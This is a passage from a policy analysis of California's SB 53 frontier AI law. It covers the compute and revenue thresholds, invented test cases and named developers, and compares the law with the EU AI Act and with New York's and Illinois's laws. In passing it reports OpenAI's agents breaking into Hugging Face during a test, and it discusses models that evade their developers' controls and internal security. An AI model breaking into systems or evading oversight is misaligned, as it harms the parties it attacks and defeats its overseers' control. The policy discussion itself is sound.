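| Bank: 10^24, $40 billion | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered | No duties |
| Subsidiary: 2 × 10^26, $50 million, controlled by a firm with $5 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | All duties |
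| Climber: 2 × 10^26, sales pass $500 million in August | Covered | From next January | From next January | Covered | Basic duties, then all from next January |

The revenue columns follow SB 53 in counting affiliates' revenue and using the preceding calendar year. If affiliates' revenue did not count, the subsidiary would have the same duties as the start-up.

Bommasani and colleagues warned that generic measures of size could cover companies like the bank. Requiring both figures leaves the bank out, but the compute condition alone would do the same. The revenue condition affects only developers that have already met the compute condition. In the table, it reduces the duties of the start-up, and those of the climber until January.

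Under SB 53, a start-up that meets the compute threshold but not the size threshold has some of the law's duties. It would have none if every duty required both thresholds, and all of them if compute alone were enough. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) accurately says that both thresholds have to be triggered "for most requirements". Some summaries are less precise, such as Steptoe's, which applies the law only to large frontier developers and would leave the start-up with no duties.

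The specialist is below both the compute and revenue thresholds, so no combination of the two covers it. Its model used about as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4o, and its scores on dangerous-capability tests don't affect its status under the law. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations would bring the specialist only into SB 53's lighter tier, which doesn't require tests for dangerous abilities.

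If the giant bought the specialist, the specialist's model would remain outside most of the law. The act adds together affiliates' revenue but not their training compute, and a developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models. The act encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it. The whistleblower rules are broader and protect reports about a catastrophic risk from any foundation model a frontier developer works on. After the purchase, a safety researcher at the giant could report the specialist's model to the Attorney General with legal protection, which this act doesn't give researchers at an independent specialist.

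For the subsidiary, it matters when the parent took control. Suppose the parent, which earned $5 billion in the preceding calendar year, buys the start-up in June. The definition counts what the developer and its affiliates earned in that year, so the most natural reading makes the start-up a large developer as soon as the sale closes. A lawyer could argue that the parent wasn't an affiliate during that year, and the text doesn't settle the matter.

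Because the act uses the previous year's revenue, the climber's duties lag behind its sales. If it releases a model in October, it has to publish only the seven basic facts, although it is already earning as much as a large developer. On January 1 it needs a complete framework, because the act gives newly large developers no grace period, but it will have known this since August. If its sales later fell below $500 million for a full year, it would return to the lighter tier the following January. Steptoe writes "fiscal year" where the statute has "calendar year", which could give the wrong date to a company whose accounts run from July to June. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (July 2026) advised companies to analyse whether they meet the thresholds, and a company like the climber would have to repeat that analysis every January.

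### Actual companies in 2026

The clearest sign that a company considers itself a large frontier developer is that it has published a framework for complying with the law. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before the duties took effect. It was the first major AI company to set out its plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of an AI system.

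OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, according to TensorFeed, a little-known site whose claims deserve some caution. TensorFeed says each major laboratory now keeps both a voluntary policy, which it can revise at any time, and a compliance framework tied to the statute. The distinction affects what outsiders can enforce, because a large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own framework.

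In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Fortune (2026) reported the group's claims that the model had reached OpenAI's high-risk level for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without the safeguards its Preparedness Framework required against a model going rogue. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The two sides disagreed about what the framework required, but not about whether SB 53 applied to OpenAI.

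California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the suit as an attempt to hold the company legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. The suit concerns liability for harm and doesn't test SB 53's thresholds.

Public estimates alone would not have settled whether OpenAI was covered. An estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute based on its test scores is below the threshold, but one based on an assumed cost is above it. If the lower estimate is right, a model like GPT-5, which very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, would need no report under SB 53, regardless of how many people used it or how much its developer earned.

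For the other big developers, the missing number varies:

- Google and Meta earn far more than $500 million a year, so compute alone decides whether they are covered. Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is well below the threshold, but that was a 2024 model, and Epoch's 2025 list had no high-precision estimate for any Google model.
- xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations by Epoch's estimate, so xAI is a frontier developer unless the estimate is more than four times too high. Its tier depends on its own revenue and on that of every company under common control with it.
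- DeepSeek could be in the lighter tier, in the full tier or outside the law. The DeepSeek-v2 model used only 10^24 operations, but the company has since raised enough money for many runs above the threshold. Its revenue for 2025, which decides its tier in 2026, would have to be added to that of its hedge-fund parent.

It is hard to name a company in the lighter tier with any confidence, because the act has no register of covered developers and companies in that tier have little reason to announce it. A developer there must have paid for a training run that would cost about $70 million in computing at Heim and Koessler's price, but had less than $500 million in revenue the year before. Well-funded laboratories with few customers fit that description.

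The seven facts don't help much either, since they include neither training compute nor revenue. If a laboratory publishes nothing, an outsider can't tell whether its model is below the threshold, the model is unreleased, or the laboratory is breaking the law. New York City's hiring law had the same weakness. An official would need the developer's training records to rule out a breach, and the act doesn't require developers to file them.

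The number of covered models is probably growing quickly. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment cited outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the threshold. A law-firm article on the legal commentary site JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 24 by the end of 2026 is broadly consistent with the 2027 projection. The number of covered developers will be much smaller, since one company may train ten of these models but is counted only once.

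SB 53 does not cover many companies that sell AI products. A firm that builds a tutoring app on another company's model is outside the law even if it has ten million customers, because it has not trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Advice in the National Law Review is for companies that "develop or deploy" frontier models, but a company that only deploys someone else's model is not a frontier developer under the enacted definitions.

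### The dispute over the $500 million line

Anthropic defends the line because it spares smaller companies "unnecessary regulatory burdens". The legislature gave a similar reason for the law's limits in its findings, where it sought to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the two thresholds give the law a clear and narrow scope for now. It also approves of using the law's reports to gather information before writing more rules, but suggests that the definition of a frontier model could be improved.

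That reason supports the compute threshold better than the revenue line, which mostly helps small companies that have already reached the frontier. Such a company can probably afford more than the lighter tier requires. At $70 million per 10^26 operations, the start-up's run would have cost about $140 million, nearly three times its annual revenue. Complying with the full duties, at the $3 million a year assumed earlier, would cost about 2 percent as much as the run. Investors who paid for the computing could also pay for the compliance staff. The better argument for leniency is that hiring takes time, and ten specialists are a lot for a laboratory of 150 people to recruit while it is training its first big model.

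The revenue threshold is hardest to defend for a laboratory that has no product. Such a laboratory's main risks come from what happens inside the company, such as a model that evades its developer's controls or a thief who copies the weights. Large developers must have plans for both. A laboratory with $1.5 billion of investors' money and no sales is not required to have either plan, although it must report a critical safety incident after it happens. The research-spending test that Anthropic proposes as an alternative to revenue would close this gap.

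Other critics object to the law more broadly. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened it, and the late rise in the revenue threshold is consistent with this. On the opposite side, Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the law's opponents, while OpenAI and Meta acknowledged good points without endorsing it.

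Investors' best-known complaint is that start-ups may have to navigate a "patchwork" of state rules. Colin McCune, who heads government affairs at a venture-capital firm, gave this warning, according to Tech.co's *California AI Bill Places New Requirements on Top Companies*. The $500 million revenue threshold largely addresses the concern within California, because a small frontier developer can meet its reporting duty on each model with a single web page, but it doesn't help a start-up that has to check a different definition in every state.

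Some also suspect that big companies want rules that hold back their rivals. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for serious incidents, and to defend better against models that get round internal security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also help OpenAI keep its head start by hindering competitors.

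If legislators imposed the monitoring only on large frontier developers, the start-up would escape the cost, and OpenAI would mostly be burdening itself and rivals with comparable resources. If they imposed it on every frontier developer, the start-up would have to pay too. But the Hugging Face attack began during a test, before any release, and the same thing could happen at a laboratory with no revenue. The reason for the rule therefore applies to small frontier developers too, and exempting them would protect competition but somewhat reduce safety.

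In November 2026, it was still an open question which developers should be covered. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, listed this among the choices that would shape how California manages AI risks for years. Eight days later, Newsom released recommendations from a new expert panel. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises one of them as state baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow", with independent testing throughout a model's development and use. CalMatters, however, reports that another of the panel's proposals, a duty to show that models can be shut down in an emergency, would apply to developers of large AI systems. Read literally, "all AI companies" would include the specialist that SB 53 misses, and perhaps the bank with its 10^24-operation model.

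## How other laws combine thresholds, and how California's can be revised

SB 53's two figures can't change without a vote of the legislature, whatever officials learn about a particular model. The European Union gives its regulators much more freedom. New York passed its own coverage rule, then replaced it with California's. Illinois adopted California's figures from the start.

### The EU's presumption

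The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on companies that offer models with "systemic risk". They must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must also reduce any risks the models pose across the EU, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The class includes any model with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

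Officials would struggle to apply that definition directly, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In the same notice, it can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, the developer of a video generator trained with 3 × 10^25 operations might argue that the model can't write code or answer questions about chemistry. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument. If it designates the model as a systemic risk, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

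The Commission can also designate a model that is below 10^25 operations. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy
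- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks, including how autonomously it works and which tools it can use
- its reach among businesses
- its number of registered end users

The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Reach is only one criterion, so a model with 12,000 business customers and weak abilities does not automatically fall into the systemic-risk class.

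The list includes measures from three of the working group's four families: cost, tested performance and impact. It has no measure of the developer itself, such as revenue or staff. SB 53 puts no duties on the specialist in the earlier comparison, but in the EU that developer would have to notify the Commission because its dangerous model took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. If training had taken 5 × 10^24 operations, the Commission could still designate the model because of its test scores, provided it was general-purpose. A model that only designs proteins might not count as general-purpose.

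The Commission can't designate a small model it doesn't know about, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify anyone. The scientific panel is supposed to help by raising alerts, but its members also have to know about a model first.

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure or update Annex XIII through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The figure was still 10^25 in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Keeping it there adds to the Commission's work every year as more models pass it, since each developer could argue for an exception. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 77 models above 10^25 operations.

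### New York's first rule and its replacement

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, the same two conditions as in SB 1047. The definition also included any model distilled from such a model, if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million.

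At Heim and Koessler's price for computing, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, and the cost condition would have decided which large runs counted. The condition was a sensible way to handle the problem of counting the computing behind a teacher model. A graduate student who trains a tiny model on a chatbot's answers spends far less than $5 million, while a company that copies most of a frontier model's ability probably spends more.

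The duties, however, applied only to a "large developer", meaning a company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A company that spent $14 million distilling a competitor's model would have trained a frontier model, but it would have needed eight such models to become a large developer. The distillation rule would therefore have added few new companies and mostly covered smaller models from existing large developers.

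This rule never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with legislative leaders to replace the computing-cost thresholds with a $500 million revenue requirement, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates her approval of the amendment to March 27, 2026. The amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

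The amended definitions in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* match California's almost word for word and no longer include the distillation rule. But New York limits the act to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research.

Unlike California, New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. A privately held company has to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. Those names could help officials work out which investors count as affiliates, although a 5 percent stake is far from control. The list still depends on companies to come forward, and the fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year,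 on top of any other penalty. Smaller frontier developers don't have to file, so they will be as hard to identify as they are in California.

### Illinois and the spread of the $500 million line

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. It has the same two thresholds as California's law and counts affiliates' revenue the same way. Its definition of a frontier developer differs slightly, covering a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, whereas California's covers a person who "has trained" one. A company that trained one frontier model in 2025 and then stopped might argue that the Illinois law does not cover it.

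The main difference is that Illinois will require large frontier developers, those above the revenue threshold, to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. California dropped a similar requirement from SB 53 before passing it. Crossing the same $500 million threshold therefore changes a company's obligations more in Illinois, so setting it at the wrong level matters more there. The 90 days give newly large developers some time to find an auditor, but they get no such extension for publishing a framework.

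The table compares the state laws with New York's original rule and the EU's. It assumes Heim and Koessler's price for computing, and "basic duties" again means the lighter tier.

| Invented case | California, Illinois and New York as amended | New York as passed in 2025 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a 2 × 10^26 model and $50 million in revenue | Basic duties | All duties, since computing cost about $140 million | Presumed systemic risk |
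| Specialist with a dangerous 4 × 10^25 model and $50 million in revenue | None | None | Presumed systemic risk |
| Company that distils a rival's frontier model in a 2 × 10^25 run, with $50 million in revenue | None | None, since it spent only about $14 million | Presumed systemic risk |
| Giant with $20 billion in revenue that distils its own frontier model in a 2 × 10^25 run | All duties, but not for the small model | All duties, including for the small model | Presumed systemic risk for both models |

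The amendment helped the start-up most. Its spending would have brought it under every duty in New York's first version, but its low revenue now leaves it in the lighter tier. Another start-up, with a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, would have had no duties under the first version because its computing would have cost less than $100 million. It now has basic ones.

The $500 million threshold is now common among American states with frontier AI laws, mainly because New York and Illinois copied California. New York amended its RAISE Act to align more closely with California's law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, and Capitol News Illinois describes the Illinois bill as modelled on the laws in the other two states. Identical definitions also make compliance easier for companies. According to Mondaq, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and designed its Frontier Governance Framework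 to fit all three laws.

Two other states adopted California's $500 million figure for the sake of uniformity, so their choice isn't evidence that the figure is right, and California's committee never explained why it chose that number. Uniformity does address part of investors' complaint about a patchwork of state rules, since a start-up can now check one definition for three states.

It may also make the figure harder to change. If California replaced revenue with research spending, a laboratory with $1.5 billion in research costs and no sales would have full duties there and basic ones in New York and Illinois. Companies would probably cite that mismatch to argue against any state moving first. New York's office must recommend any updates to the state's law in yearly reports from 2028, and Illinois's emergency management agency must do the same from 2029. Another Illinois bill, the *AI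 Safety Measures Act*, would have had a state department review the definitions specifically, as California does, but it went back to a Senate committee in May 2026.

### The missing federal definition

SB 53 requires reviewers to align their recommendations with any federal definition, if doing so is consistent with the act's purposes. President Biden's 2023 executive order came closest to setting a federal threshold, using 10^26 operations for some reporting duties, but President Trump rescinded it. A July 2026 Mondaq article reports that a later Trump order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models without a compute figure, and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers. Federal AI legislation was unlikely in the near term, according to the article.

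SB 53 requires reviewers to consider similar thresholds in federal "law, guidance, or regulations", but they have to align with a federal definition only if it was adopted in a law or regulation (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). A figure that the NSA director picked for a voluntary scheme would probably count as guidance, so California's reviewers would have to consider it but would not have to adopt it.

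Even a definition passed by Congress wouldn't completely bind California's reviewers. If Congress set a threshold of 10^27 operations, they could conclude that leaving out every model between 10^26 and 10^27 would defeat the purposes of a law about catastrophic risk, and recommend keeping the lower figure. If Congress instead defined frontier models by dangerous capabilities, as the Center for Data Innovation wants, the definition would fit SB 53's purposes well but do badly on the factors that favour early and simple answers. The statute doesn't specify how reviewers should weigh those factors against the duty to align with federal definitions.

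Congress could also override state laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at a uniform national AI policy. SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, responded that his law would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A national standard based on SB 53 is easier to propose now that three states use the same definitions, because Congress could copy a rule that the largest developers already follow.

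### California's yearly review

California's Department of Technology has to review SB 53's three definitions by January 1, 2027 and every year after that. Under the statute, the definition of a frontier model should cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", the definition of a frontier developer should cover companies that are themselves at the frontier, and the definition of a large frontier developer should cover well-resourced frontier developers. The department can recommend new definitions or no change.

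It has to consider five factors: the three drawn from the working group's practical tests, similar thresholds elsewhere, and input from academics, industry, the open-source community and governments.

The goals matter more than the factors, because they limit what the department can aim for. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year from Grok-3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations in early 2025, they would reach about 10^28 by the middle of 2027, a hundred times SB 53's threshold. A company that trained its best model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations that year would count as a frontier developer under the current definition, even though its model would be far from the frontier. The department would then have good grounds for recommending a higher threshold. The law firm Orrick expects the review to work mostly in this direction. Its *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial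 Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the yearly recommendations as a remedy for "scope creep", in which cheaper computing and more investment bring more developers over a fixed threshold.

Raising the compute threshold makes less sense for a law about catastrophic risk than for one meant to monitor the leading developers. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 2027 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2025, and the legislature thought the 2025 model was worth a public report.

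The goals could also support a lower compute figure. GPT-5 was one of the best models in the world when OpenAI released it, although it very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, which may itself have been below 10^26 operations. If "the frontier" refers to what models can do, a definition that leaves out a model like GPT-5 fails the statute's goal, and the department could recommend a lower figure or a test of ability as an alternative. The wording helps much less with small, specialised models. A biology model trained on 10^24 operations might be dangerous without being at the frontier of AI development in any ordinary sense, and the department would have to leave it to the Legislature.

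The California Department of Technology collected public input through an online form with a field for each definition, and considered only responses that arrived before June 1, 2026. It planned information sessions to explain the process. The form's privacy notice allows the department to publish every response under the submitter's name, but sets no date for doing so. The department also asks people not to include confidential or proprietary information. That is reasonable because responses may become public, but it excludes the evidence the department needs most, since developers tend to keep their models' training compute secret. The department may therefore have to judge a compute threshold using the same outside estimates as everyone else.

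The deadline also fell before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and before OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August. The department could recommend changes like those Anthropic proposed in June, which would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations and let research spending substitute for revenue. The statute requires the department to assess recent developments, so it can consider these events and proposals even though the form has closed.

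California keeps a public register of the reports its agencies owe the Legislature. As of August 2026, the register's entry, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed the first report as due January 1, 2027 and none as filed.

The department can't change the law's figures. Once it reports, the Legislature can adopt its recommendations, change them or ignore them. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect the following January. A bill based on the first report and moving at the same pace would take effect on January 1, 2028, nineteen months after the department stopped taking input. If the compute used to train the best models grows fourfold a year, it would increase about ninefold over those nineteen months. The Legislature can act faster, because a bill passed by two-thirds of each house can take effect immediately. SB 53 passed both houses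 with more than two-thirds of the vote.

The expert panel that Newsom convened in autumn 2026 also recommended licensing auditors, having state officials assign them to companies, and making developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters. Legislators could introduce bills from December 7, 2026, before the department's report was due. If they attach mandatory audits and emergency shutdown orders to the existing definitions, the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million will have much heavier consequences than when legislators chose them. Heim and Koessler advised matching the burden of a duty to the quality of the metric, and neither figure has become a better guide to danger since 2025.

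### Fixed lines and official discretion

Fixed thresholds give developers more certainty, though less than they appear to. A company with $300 million in revenue last year knows it isn't a large frontier developer this year, unless someone disputes who its affiliates are. Compute is harder to be sure about, because nobody in California has clear authority to issue binding answers on how to count a restarted training run or a teacher model's output. New York's new office can make rules to implement that state's law, which should let it answer such questions without changing the thresholds.

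In the EU, a developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train is covered by default. A developer below that threshold can't be sure it will stay exempt, because the Commission may designate its model later. This uncertainty is probably tolerable for a company whose model has ordinary test scores and few business customers. It is worse for a company that has just released a surprisingly good small model, but regulators also have the most reason to look at that company.

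In principle, the Commission could use its discretion to designate a dangerous small model in weeks, while the Legislature would need months to write a rule that covered it, and that rule would usually apply to many other companies too. In practice, the Commission might take longer. Under the Digital Services Act, it designated ChatGPT ten months after OpenAI reported more than twice the required number of users. A regulator with discretion has to investigate, justify its decision and expect a lawsuit, whereas a company that crosses a fixed threshold is covered automatically.

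The effect on lobbying is harder to judge. Once a legislature sets a threshold, no single company can negotiate an exemption, and changing the threshold requires a public vote. But these protections don't apply while the threshold is being set. SB 53's revenue threshold rose fivefold in the last weeks before passage without any published reason, and New York replaced its coverage rule as part of an agreement at signing. Companies that get the threshold they want at that stage benefit from how hard it is to change.

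A regulator with discretion faces pressure for as long as the law exists. In the EU, each developer that argues for an exception knows far more about its model than the officials who decide, and much of the argument happens out of public view. Discretion can also expose companies to government pressure, which is a reasonable worry if a single official decides whom a law covers. California's business groups made a version of this argument when they objected to giving the Attorney General unchecked authority.

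California could give its officials some discretion without going as far as the EU. For example, the Legislature could let the Department of Technology adjust the compute threshold each year within a range of 10^25 to 10^27 operations, provided it published its reasons and gave several months' notice. Developers would know the limits in advance, and officials could respond to a change like the one GPT-5 represented without waiting for a new law. This would not help if compute stopped being a useful measure. Replacing the measure would change which kinds of company the law covers, and legislators have a much stronger claim to make that decision themselves.
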